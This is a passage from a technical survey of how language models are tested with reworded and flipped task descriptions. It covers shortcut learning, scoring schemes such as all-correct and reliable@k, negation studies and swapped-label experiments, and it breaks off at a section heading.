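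Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case from SNLI, the inference dataset. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that neither word alone carried any information about the label but the two together determined it. A model that sees both sentences can therefore get every item right without doing any inference. They also found a milder pattern of this kind in the real data, where adding just the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model's input raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%.

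A shortcut can also use the order of the options. In an example pair from Johnson and Marasović, the first question is which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and the second is which has less. The answers are Marsilea and Brabejum, respectively. A model that always names Marsilea fails the pair, but one that picks the first name for "more" and the second for "less" passes without knowing anything about plants. A paraphrase that swaps the two names would expose this shortcut.

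Rewording also misses some shortcuts. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a line of people through statements about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked about the two people at the ends. They then reworded some of the statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffled them. The person at the front appears in only one statement, which puts them ahead of someone. A model can find that statement and answer correctly without linking the others, however the statements are worded. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this, so they don't treat success as evidence of multi-step reasoning.

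### What a pass can and cannot show

Gardner and colleagues, who introduced contrast sets, write that the sets have "only negative predictive power". A wrong answer shows that the model's decision boundary differs from the correct one near the original input, but right answers can't confirm that the two match there, because nobody can label every nearby input. The joint score is therefore an upper bound on how well they match. Testing with different descriptions has the same limit, because an evaluator tries only a few of the unlimited possible wordings.

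A pass rules out the shortcuts that would have failed. In the review example, passing the flip rules out the blind model, and passing the paraphrase rules out the keyword model. A rule that gives the right answers on all three descriptions would still pass.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Back to Square One* that shortcuts can survive joint scoring. They counted a Winograd pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. RoBERTa-large, a language model of that period, scored 89.7% on single sentences and 79.4% on pairs. The researchers then removed the two candidate nouns from the text, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". These should be impossible to solve, yet the model still got both members right in 40.4% of pairs. Joint scoring made shortcuts less effective, but the researchers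 note that a group still counts as correct if a shortcut solves every item in it.

By 2019 several systems scored around 90% on Winograd sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, who included some of the test's developers, concluded that solving these sentences is no substitute for the ability to reason with common sense.

A model can also pass tests over a wide range of problem sizes and fail just beyond that range. In the study by Jiang and Zhai, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort answered 99.9% of the original questions and 99.4% of the reworded ones correctly for lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the reworded one, a 29-point gap of which there was little sign in the results for shorter lines. The longer test also presented the statements differently, so length may not be the only cause.

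### Whether more varied flips help

More varied descriptions catch more shortcuts. In the table above, the "not" rule passes one flip but fails the next three descriptions. The kind of variety matters, because the rule would pass even a hundred flips if they all inserted "not".

*Competency Problems* examines when small edits to inputs remove existing links between a single word and the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the edits should change the correct answer about half the time for each word they affect. Their evidence comes from two contrast sets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the single-word cues disappeared. In a set of IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the answer, and the cues were about as strong as before.

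For descriptions, this means that adding "not" should produce a paraphrase about as often as a flip. The test should include both "Is this review positive or not?", which is a paraphrase of "Is this review positive?", and "Is this review not positive?", which is a flip. Some flips should contain no negation word. The result is more a guideline than a guarantee, because its proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic for edits that people make.

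The choice of negation words also matters. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) collects over 200 of them, including single words, phrases, prefixes and suffixes, and notes that earlier work often used only a few, such as "not" and "never". Training on the prefixes and suffixes improved models much more than training on single words, which suggests that models handle the types unevenly. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows that training on edits that change only a few of the relevant features can be worse than training without edits. That result is about training, but a test is narrow in the same way if its flips all change the same feature.

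Even an ordinary change of vocabulary can change which of two models scores higher. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original questions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%.

Varying the descriptions can't rule out every shortcut, because each new description exposes only the shortcuts that fail on it. Feng and colleagues argue that listing every way a model might cheat is infeasible, because anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

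## Paraphrased descriptions: construction, scoring and results

An evaluator who tests paraphrases can reuse the reference answers and needs only new wordings. Crowd workers wrote the paraphrases for ZEST, but most researchers now use a language model. This makes it easier to produce many wordings per item but harder to be sure that each one kept the meaning.

Studies also differ in which part of the prompt they reword. A multiple-choice prompt usually contains a task description, such as "Answer with the letter of the correct option", followed by a question, which is the input. Rewording the question tests whether the model recognises the same input in other words, so it gives only indirect evidence about how the model handles task descriptions. The 2026 studies below reworded questions, while two studies from 2025 reworded task descriptions.

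### Writing and checking the wordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* describes one of the more careful procedures. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, guided by hints such as reordering the clauses or sounding more formal. Three filters then removed bad ones. The first rejected any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. The second used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the two questions meant the same thing. The third used a model trained for natural language inference and kept a paraphrase only if each version entailed the other. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92.4% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark.

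Replacing words with synonyms is riskier. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had Llama-3.3-70B do this throughout multiple-choice items, including the answer options. They told it to preserve technical terms but report no human check of the results. In their example, about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". The original name is part of what the question tests, so a wrong answer after this change does not necessarily show that the model is sensitive to mere rewording.

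### Combining several wordings into one score

Suppose a model classifies five film reviews under three wordings of the same description.

| Review | "Is this review positive?" | "Does the reviewer like the film?" | "Is this a favourable review?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | right | right | wrong |
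| Accuracy | 100% | 80% | 60% |

A benchmark that used only the first wording would report 100%. With all three, there are at least four ways to arrive at a single number:

- Average accuracy is the share of all 15 answers that are right, which is 80%.
- A majority vote takes the most common answer for each review. All five of those are right, so the score is 100%.
- The worst case is the accuracy under the least favourable wording, 60%.
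- The all-correct score counts only the reviews that the model got right under every wording. There are two, so it is 40%.

A second model might get one review wrong under all three wordings and the other four right under all three. It would score 80% on every measure. Its average accuracy would equal the first model's, but the first would score higher on majority vote and the second on the other two measures. Majority vote suits someone who plans to ask each question several ways and use the most common answer. The all-correct score is the relevant one for the claim that a model performs the described task however a user words it.

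The all-correct score can't exceed the worst case, because a review the model gets right under every wording is also right under the worst one. The worst case can't exceed the average. (Some researchers call the all-correct score "worst case" because it uses the worst answer to each item.) Adding more wordings can lower the all-correct score but can't raise it, so the score means little without the number of wordings.

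This form of joint correctness is scored per input and requires a correct answer under every wording, whereas the ZEST rule pairs whole tasks and takes one paraphrase at a time.

### reliable@k and IFEval++

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, applied all-correct scoring to instructions and called it reliable@k. For a case with k related prompts, reliable@k is 1 if the model's responses to all k prompts pass and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all cases, and reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy.

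Dong and colleagues started from IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Because these prompts are instructions, varying them changes the task description itself. In a pilot experiment, they took 48 prompts with length requirements and tried each with three relations ("at least", "at most" and "around") and 76 word counts, which made 10,944 prompts. With Qwen3-8B, even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many cases fail.

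The full benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 cases. Each contains the original prompt and nine variants written by a language model, three of each kind.

| Kind | Example | Is it a paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words | – |
| Rephrasing | The same request in other words, with the same minimum | Yes |
| Added distractor | The original plus a request to separate paragraphs with a single blank line | No, it adds a requirement, though the program checks only the original ones |
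| Reconfiguration | The same post with around 450 words | No, it changes the requirement |

Only the rephrased prompts are paraphrases. An 800-word post satisfies "at least 400 words" but not "around 450 words", so the reconfigured prompt is closer to a semantic flip. When a prompt had no number to adjust, such as a request for output in the JSON data format, the researchers kept the requirement and changed the rest of the task.

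A second language model, GPT-5-mini, checked every variant. Its prompt included the code that would mark the responses, so it could compare each variant's requirements with what the code would test. To test the checker, Dong and colleagues deliberately put errors into 900 variants, and it caught 898. They had used those 900 to improve the checker's prompt, so a fairer test is a further 3,000 flawed variants, of which it caught 2,997. Planted errors may still be easier to spot than accidental ones. The researchers also point out that GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of cases, which it couldn't have done if many of the variants were impossible.

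They tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. GPT-5 had the smallest relative fall from its IFEval accuracy and Qwen3-0.6B had the largest. The table shows results for these two models and three others, in percent. Each group of four consists of the original prompt and its three variants of one kind.

| Model | IFEval accuracy | All 4, rephrasings | All 4, distractors | All 4, reconfigurations | All 10 | Relative fall, 1 to 10 |
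|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 | 61.8 |

Only three of the nine variants behind GPT-5's 18.3% are paraphrases, so that figure doesn't isolate its sensitivity to paraphrase. On the original and its three rephrasings alone, GPT-5 loses 5.5 points, or 5.7% of its accuracy, and Qwen3-0.6B loses 28.6% of its accuracy. GPT-5's loss is smaller here partly because four prompts give a model fewer chances to fail than ten. But rephrasings also lower every model's accuracy in the table less than the other two kinds of variant do in groups of the same size.

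Some fall is inevitable for any model that makes mistakes. If GPT-5 were 95.9% accurate on each of four wordings and its failures were independent, it would pass all four in 0.959⁴, or 84.6%, of cases. It actually passed 90.4%, so it tends to fail on the same cases whatever the wording.

Randomness in a model's output also causes instability. When the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B each unchanged IFEval prompt ten times with the usual randomness on, it passed all ten times on 85.6% of them, 6.5 points below its ordinary accuracy. The three rephrasings, tested with the randomness off, lowered its score by 3.2 points.

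The rankings changed too. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval accuracy but 7th on how often it passed all ten prompts. One of the models it overtook was Qwen3-8B, which had higher accuracy (87.6%) but passed all ten prompts in only 58.8% of cases. But on the rephrasings alone, Qwen3-8B stayed ahead, with 79.5% to Gemma's 77.8%. For this pair, at least, the reversal depended on the prompts that change the requirement.

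Adding more rephrasings makes the test harder, up to about 16 wordings. It can also reveal differences between models. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini scored about the same on small groups of wordings, but GPT-4.1-mini scored increasingly higher than Qwen3-8B as the groups grew.

Training can also raise the score. After fine-tuning on new variants of the IFEval prompts, Qwen2.5-7B passed all ten prompts in more than 45% of cases, up from 34.8%, whereas training on general instructions slightly lowered its score. The new variants came from the same 541 original prompts, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of instructions.

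### Rewording the questions in benchmarks

*Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models on reworded questions from two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH-500). The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, in percent, and shows how much the measures differ on real data. The last column shows how often human checkers agreed with the paraphrase filters.

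| Benchmark | Original wording | Average | Majority vote | All correct | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 25.0 | 96.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 58.5 | 98.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 70.0 | 92.4 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 84.6 | 94.6 |

The average score is at most 4.3 points below the score on the original wording, and the majority-vote score is even closer to the original. The all-correct score is 10 to 24 points below the original. The averages change little partly because gains and losses cancel out. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of the questions it had got right in the original wording when scored by majority vote, and gained 7.2% of those it had not got right.

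The largest drop, on GSM8K, is also the least trustworthy. GSM8K's school word problems are easier than those in MATH-500, and GPT-4.1 does equally well on both in the original wording. Yet its all-correct score is much lower on GSM8K, where human checkers found the paraphrases least reliable and each question had more than eight of them on average. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode shows the same pattern, with 71.1% on GSM8K and 93.6% on MATH-500. Some GSM8K paraphrases probably changed the problem, and a single one is enough to fail the whole group. When the researchers required a second language model to approve each paraphrase, human agreement rose to about 97.7%, but a substantial gap remained between the best and worst results for each question. Bad paraphrases can't easily explain the TruthfulQA result either, since human agreement there was already 98.0% and GPT-4.1 still lost 17.8 points.

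The quality of the rewording also helps explain why two other studies have different results for synonyms. Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on reworded questions, passages and answer options, but left the instruction unchanged. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points, while rearranging the sentences lowered them by 1.64. The gap was much narrower on SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text in a passage. Synonyms lowered F1 by 3.38 points and rearrangement lowered it by 2.72. On AMEGA, a set of clinical questions marked out of 50, synonyms lowered scores by 1.25 points and rearrangement by 0.54.

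Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found almost no such effect in *Brittlebench*. They had GPT-4o reword the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, by changing the words, changing the sentence structure, or paraphrasing freely. Three annotators rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Changing the words lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 0.83 points on average across the six benchmarks. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, synonyms lowered the same model's MMLU score by 9.3 points. The benchmarks and prompts differ, but the most likely reason for the large gap is that Kostić and colleagues reworded the answer options, sometimes replacing the established name of a theory, while *Brittlebench* reworded only the questions.

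Kostić and colleagues report that larger models' scores fell more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop) and take this as evidence that scale doesn't bring robustness. This evidence also calls for caution, because their smallest models already scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing and so had little room to fall. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models' scores tended to fall less.

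For each model, Romanou and colleagues report the result for whichever of the three kinds of paraphrase gave the lowest score. In prompts without worked examples, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points and the six open models lost at most 1.18. Llama-3.1-8B did better on all three kinds than on the original questions. The researchers suggest that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to read because they standardise the wording. GPT-5, however, which they ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66 points. It also lost 3.68 points when they only put spaces around the punctuation, so the drop was probably not specific to paraphrase.

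Paraphrasing was one of many changes the study tested, and the better-known figures also reflect the others. The reported maximum fall of about 21% matches the result for Llama-3.1-8B with five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but that figure covers every kind of change, including typing errors.

The study also introduces a measure of how much of a model's unevenness comes from the form of the prompt. It gives each answer a 1 or a 0 and splits the variance of these marks into two parts:

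total variance = variance between items + average variance within items.

The first part reflects questions that are consistently easy or hard for the model, and the second reflects questions it gets right in one form and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the second part as a share of the total. In the film-review example, both models have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The first model has a variance of 2/9 on each of three reviews and zero on the other two, which averages 0.133, so its brittleness is 0.133/0.16, or 83%. The second model's brittleness is zero. Romanou and colleagues found values of about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, again with all the kinds of change combined. A model that fails the same questions every time has low brittleness, so the score doesn't measure correctness.

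### Whether rigid marking creates the sensitivity

All of these scores depend on how responses are marked right or wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from this marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks. They kept the questions the same but used 12 versions of the instruction template, varying the wording, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer.

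They mainly criticize a common shortcut in marking multiple-choice tests. The evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the highest as its choice, without reading the model's response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model read the full responses and compared them with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became more stable. The average correlation between the rankings under any two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical order.

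Automatic marking can produce stable rankings as long as it accepts right answers in unexpected forms. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were as stable as with a language model as judge (0.96 in both cases).

The objection is convincing for average accuracy but weaker for joint scores. To check the judge, people marked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the responses were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign of stability. The other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, so the share of questions that a model got right at least once was 27 points higher than the share it got right every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was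 48 points. Rigid matching can't account for these gaps, because people did the marking.

IFEval++ provides separate evidence because a program checks its requirements by counting or searching. A 380-word post falls short of 400 words however it is worded, so unrecognised synonyms are unlikely to explain GPT-5's 5.5-point loss on rephrased prompts. Programs can be rigid in other ways, and Dong and colleagues had to repair one that could count only the letters a to z, although its prompt asked for the "#" character. But a flaw like that affects every wording of a prompt alike. It would create a difference between wordings only if the rephrasing led the model to use a format that the program wrongly rejects, which is possible for some requirements and unlikely for others.

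The requirement to write entirely in capital letters is unlikely to be scored wrongly, since the program only has to look for lowercase letters. It also had the largest drop of the 25 requirements. Six leading models, including GPT-5, met it 79.7% of the time on average, but met it on all ten prompts in only 38.7% of cases. The 38.7% figure covers distractors and reconfigurations as well as rephrasings.

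## Flipped descriptions: construction, scoring and results

An evaluator can keep the original reference answers when paraphrasing a task description but needs new ones when flipping it. Depending on what the flip changes, the new answers may be easy or hard to get, and an input may have more than one correct answer.

### What a flip can change

| What changes | Base | Flip | Correct answers to the flip |
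|---|---|---|---|
| The target | "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" | The same question about a canyon | One, which someone must find in the passage |
| The polarity of a yes-or-no question | "Is this review positive?" | "Is this review negative?" | One |
| The polarity of an open question | "What is the capital of Spain?" | "What is not the capital of Spain?" | Any city except Madrid |
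| The output, by a fixed rule | Solve this arithmetic problem | Solve it and return twice the answer | One, double the old reference |
| The output, with a free choice | Choose the correct option | Choose an incorrect option | Three of the four options |
| The meaning of the labels | POS means favourable | POS means unfavourable | One, the old label swapped |

Flips of the target, like those in ZEST, take the most work because people have to answer the new question for every passage. When the output or the labels are flipped, a program can derive the new answers from the old ones, which probably explains why so many studies use these flips. But a label has a clear opposite only if there are exactly two labels, so neutral reviews have to be excluded.

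Guessing is more likely to succeed when the flip has several correct answers. For example, if the original description asks for the one correct option out of four and the flip asks for an incorrect one, a guesser gets the original right 25% of the time and the flip right 75% of the time. Its joint score is therefore 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. A model that ignores the flip still gets a joint score of zero.

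### Early tests with misleading and negated prompts

For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompts for natural language inference. Some described the task properly and others asked for something else. They always scored answers against the inference labels, so a model that followed a misleading prompt should have done badly.

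T0++, a model trained to follow written prompts, scored 78% on the question "Are we justified in saying" followed by the second sentence, and also 78% on "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so the correct answer to the grammar question was always "yes", which would have matched only 52.7% of the labels. To reach 78%, T0++ must have answered "no" to at least a quarter of the items, and all of those answers were wrong for the grammar question.

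This result came from a model that saw no examples of the task. Most of the study's other results came from models that had seen between 4 and 256 labelled examples and could have learned the task from them regardless of the prompt. Those results are therefore weaker evidence that a model disregards its instructions.

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, took 300 items from each of nine datasets and reversed the tasks by changing words in the prompts, such as "correct" to "incorrect" or "natural ending" to "unnatural ending". Larger versions of GPT-3 did better on the original prompts and worse on the reversed ones. The average of the two scores stayed near 50%, which Jang and colleagues took as a sign that the models treated the two prompts as identical.

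The average alone doesn't support that conclusion. As with the invented film-review models, ignoring the prompt and guessing both give an average of 50%, provided that every wrong option counts as correct under negation. Always choosing a wrong option does too. The better evidence is that the two scores moved in opposite directions as the models grew, because guessing would have left both scores unchanged.

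Fine-tuning on negated prompts improved performance on those prompts but damaged performance on the originals. The average was again about 50%, which hid both changes. Three 13-year-olds averaged 31.3 points higher than the best method on a sample of the items. They saw different items under the two kinds of prompt, however, so nobody can calculate a joint score for them.

### The failure rate and the joint score

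Farajidizaji and Raina, in their July 2026 study of paired instructions, looked at each item under both descriptions. They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model family, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each of three tasks had its own flip:

- In multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose an incorrect option.
- In sentiment classification, it had to return the opposite of the true sentiment.
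- In arithmetic word problems, it had to return twice the answer.

They used three datasets per task and three wordings of each instruction. Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate, which covers only the items that the model answers correctly under the base description:

failure rate = (items with the original correct answer under both descriptions) / (items with the correct answer under the base description).

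Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly. Under the flip, it repeats the true sentiment for 30 of those 90. Its failure rate is 30/90, or 33%. For the other 60 reviews it was right under the base and then changed its answer. If the only possible answers are "positive" and "negative", changing a correct answer always produces the opposite, so it was right under both descriptions 60 times out of 100. In general,

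joint score = base accuracy × (1 − failure rate).

The same holds for choosing an incorrect option, since every option except the correct one is acceptable. This requires the model to give one of the listed answers. Farajidizaji and Raina ensured this by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted letters or labels at the start of the response.

The formula gives these approximate joint scores, in percent, for Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews), RACE-Middle (reading questions for schoolchildren) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

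| Parameters | Rotten Tomatoes, base accuracy | Rotten Tomatoes, failure rate | Rotten Tomatoes, joint | RACE-Middle, joint | ARC-Challenge, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 82.5 | 93.6 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 2B | 84.6 | 84.1 | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| 4B | 89.1 | 36.8 | 56 | 17 | 59 |
| 9B | 90.4 | 49.9 | 45 | 69 | 76 |
| 27B | 92.0 | 8.6 | 84 | 91 | 97 |

(They are approximate because the published accuracies and failure rates are averages over three wordings, and multiplying two averages isn't the same as averaging the products.)

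On Rotten Tomatoes, base accuracy rises by less than 10 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the joint score rises from about 5% to 84%. The two smallest models' joint scores are below random guessing on all three datasets. They do the original tasks fairly well, but mostly keep doing them after the instruction changes.

A low failure rate does not always mean that a model is following the flipped description. On ARC-Challenge, the 0.8B model has a lower failure rate than the 2B model (79.8% against 92.1%), perhaps because its answers are less stable. If a change in the prompt moves its answer from the correct option to any other, that counts as following the flip.

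Accuracy on the flip alone would be misleading in a different way. When told to give the opposite sentiment, the 27B model gave the true one for 10.0% of the items in a dataset of short informal texts, although its failure rate was only 2.7%. Most of the difference comes from texts that the model had already misclassified. If it classifies a favourable comment as unfavourable and then reverses that label as instructed, it gives the true label, which looks like a failure to follow the instruction.

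For arithmetic, the formula gives only an upper bound. If the answer is 7, the flip requires 14, but in the failure rate, 15 or 3 also counts as a changed answer. The 2B model solved 39.8% of one set of problems and had a failure rate of 24.2%, far below its rates on the other two tasks. Arithmetic mistakes probably explain part of that gap. They are a less likely explanation for the 27B model's result on MultiArith, where it solved 97.0% of the problems but, when told to double the answer, returned the original answer to 17.7% of those it had solved. The 9B model's failure rate on MultiArith was 5.2%.

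### A flip also needs paraphrases

The results depend heavily on how the flip is worded. On the multiple-choice and sentiment datasets, the three wordings of the base description gave almost the same accuracy, with standard deviations below 2 points. For the flips, the standard deviation of the failure rate reached 47.5 points.

That figure is for the 9B model on FinancialPhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news, where the failure rate averaged 57.3% across three wordings of the same request. For three failure rates to vary that much around this average, one must be below 7% and another above 80%. One of the wordings was "Classify the sentiment of the following text, then return the opposite sentiment", and the others differed mainly in spelling out the steps.

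An evaluator who tried only one wording could have concluded either that the 9B model almost always follows the flip or that it usually ignores it. Results varied most across wordings for the 4B and 9B models, which neither consistently followed the flip nor consistently ignored it. This variation also makes the dip at 9B in the Rotten Tomatoes column hard to interpret, because the failure rates behind the 56% and 45% figures have standard deviations of 30 and 37 points.

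### Open questions with "not"

Yoon and colleagues (October 2026) added negations to questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images. Their final dataset has 105,048 prompt pairs. They first checked whether the model answered the original question correctly, then whether its answer changed under negation, and finally whether the new answer was of the right type, such as a city for a question about a capital. Multiplying the rates at which the model passed each check gives a rough joint score.

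| Model | Original correct | Correct answer repeated under negation | Rough joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 31% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 10% |

Gemma 3-27B had the lowest repetition rate of the eight models and Llama 3.1-8B the highest. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, fell in between, so the problem isn't confined to small open models. The joint scores are also low because many of the original questions are difficult. Claude Sonnet 5 has a higher joint score than Gemma, despite a slightly higher repetition rate, because it answered more of the original questions correctly.

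Models tended to repeat an answer more often when they were more confident of it. One might expect the opposite, since someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain also knows which answer to avoid. The mechanism described earlier, in which negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a default one, may explain this, because a stronger original answer must be weakened more before the default one replaces it.

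The researchers found signs of this inside Gemma 3-12B. One attention head, a component that moves information between parts of the prompt, normally helps retrieve the original answer from words such as "Spain". When the model avoided the original answer, negation cut the head's attention to those words from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated the original answer, attention fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. The model responded to "not" in both cases, but too weakly in the second to avoid the original answer.

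A model's default answer to negated questions causes a separate problem. A model that defaults to "Paris" whenever a question about capitals contains "not" will be right about Spain and wrong about France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could compare, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their default for negated questions of that type.

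Training can make this shortcut worse while improving the score. Ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions from one benchmark raised Gemma 3-12B's rate of changed answers there from 58.1% to 96.8%, but about 92% of its replies within each question type were then identical. Direct preference optimization made the model change its answer every time, but only 42.8% of the new answers were of the right type. Yoon and colleagues' method, which requires a larger correction when the model is more confident, reached 96.6% with varied answers of the right type. It also raised the rate from 46.9% to 85.0% on the five benchmarks not used in training.

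### Whether "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a fair question

People rarely ask such a question, and someone who received it might reasonably assume a typo and answer "Madrid". It also has thousands of correct answers. Strictly speaking, even "a banana" would be correct if the researchers didn't require the answer to be a city.

Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check whether each question was grammatical, whether the negation was unambiguous, and whether it applied to the whole of the original question. They told it not to fail a question for being unusual in conversation or for having many valid answers. It rejected 17.1% of 126,756 candidates, mostly because of what the negation applied to. Of the questions that failed for that reason, 84.3% used "never", which brings in time as well as negation. For example, Kolkata, a former capital, is a good answer to "What is not the capital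 of India?" but a doubtful answer to "What is never the capital of India?"

Three of the authors assessed 240 of the questions and found almost no problems with grammar or ambiguity. All three agreed on what the negation applied to in 77.1% of the questions, and their majority verdict matched the model's in 84.6%. The marking of answers was more reliable, with people and GPT-5.6 Luna agreeing on whether an answer repeated the original in 98.0% of the cases compared. These checks establish that the questions have a clear literal meaning, but not how often people would answer them literally, which is the comparison needed to address the objection.

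The results do not fit very well with the idea that models charitably correct "not" as a typing error. The same models gave a suitable alternative in many cases, so they did not consistently ignore the word. A charitable reader would also have no reason to ignore it more often when the original answer was one of the model's defaults. Still, some of the repetition may be charity, and the range of 37% to 71% is best read as how often models fail to take an odd question literally. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by using a closed question, such as "Which of these cities is not the capital of Spain?", or a yes-or-no question that people might really ask.

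### Swapped labels

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reversed the labels' meaning in the examples but left the written instruction unchanged. Eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters received a prompt asking them to label reviews POS or NEG, followed by up to eight examples with the labels swapped. The paper concludes that models of this size can't learn the reversed meaning from examples. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero in every condition.

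That rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed the descriptions perfectly. It counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, and no single answer can match both.

The share of answers that matched the swapped labels is more useful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given eight examples, matched them 52.6% of the time on SST-2, a set of film reviews. Its accuracy against the true labels fell steadily from 86.6% with one swapped example to 47.4% with eight. On another set of film reviews, Mistral-7B followed the swapped labels 63% of the time. These models did not reliably adopt the new meaning, but the examples clearly affected them, and more examples might have had a larger effect.

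It also isn't clear that following the examples was right, because the instruction was to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, and the examples contradicted the ordinary meaning of those labels. In a proper flip, the description would include the new meaning ("write NEG if the review is favourable"), so that there is one correct answer.

Webson and Pavlick had already found that models are sensitive to the meaning of labels. After 32 training examples, the small language model ALBERT had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant entailment and "no" meant no entailment than when the two words were swapped. The choice of label words mattered more than whether the prompt described the right task.

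### Robots given the wrong instruction

Flipping the target can also test a model that takes actions. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues studied models that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They kept the scene the same, replaced the instruction with one for a different task, and recorded how often the robot still completed the original task.

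The results for OpenVLA-OFT, one of these models, varied with the set of tasks. In one set, each scene shows which object the robot should fetch, and the model still fetched that object 96% of the time when the instruction named something else. In a second set, where the tasks differ in the location of a bowl, it completed the original task 74% of the time. In a third, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the goal, and the model never completed the original task. The same model can therefore seem to ignore language or to depend on it completely, depending on the tasks used. As with the arithmetic problems, failing to do the original task doesn't prove that the model followed the changed instruction.

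The study also illustrates why an evaluator needs both paraphrases and flips. OpenVLA-OFT lost almost nothing from paraphrases in the first set of tasks, as expected if it was barely using the instruction. An older model, OpenVLA, did use the instruction, and a single paraphrase lowered its success on the bowl tasks from 85.6% to 47.6%. After training on reworded instructions, it succeeded 83.6% of the time with a paraphrase. It doesn't seem to have achieved this by learning to ignore the instruction, because when given the wrong instruction it completed the original task only 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% before the training.

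One of the authors judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases had changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. Excluding those 78 made little difference to the losses.

### Inability or reluctance

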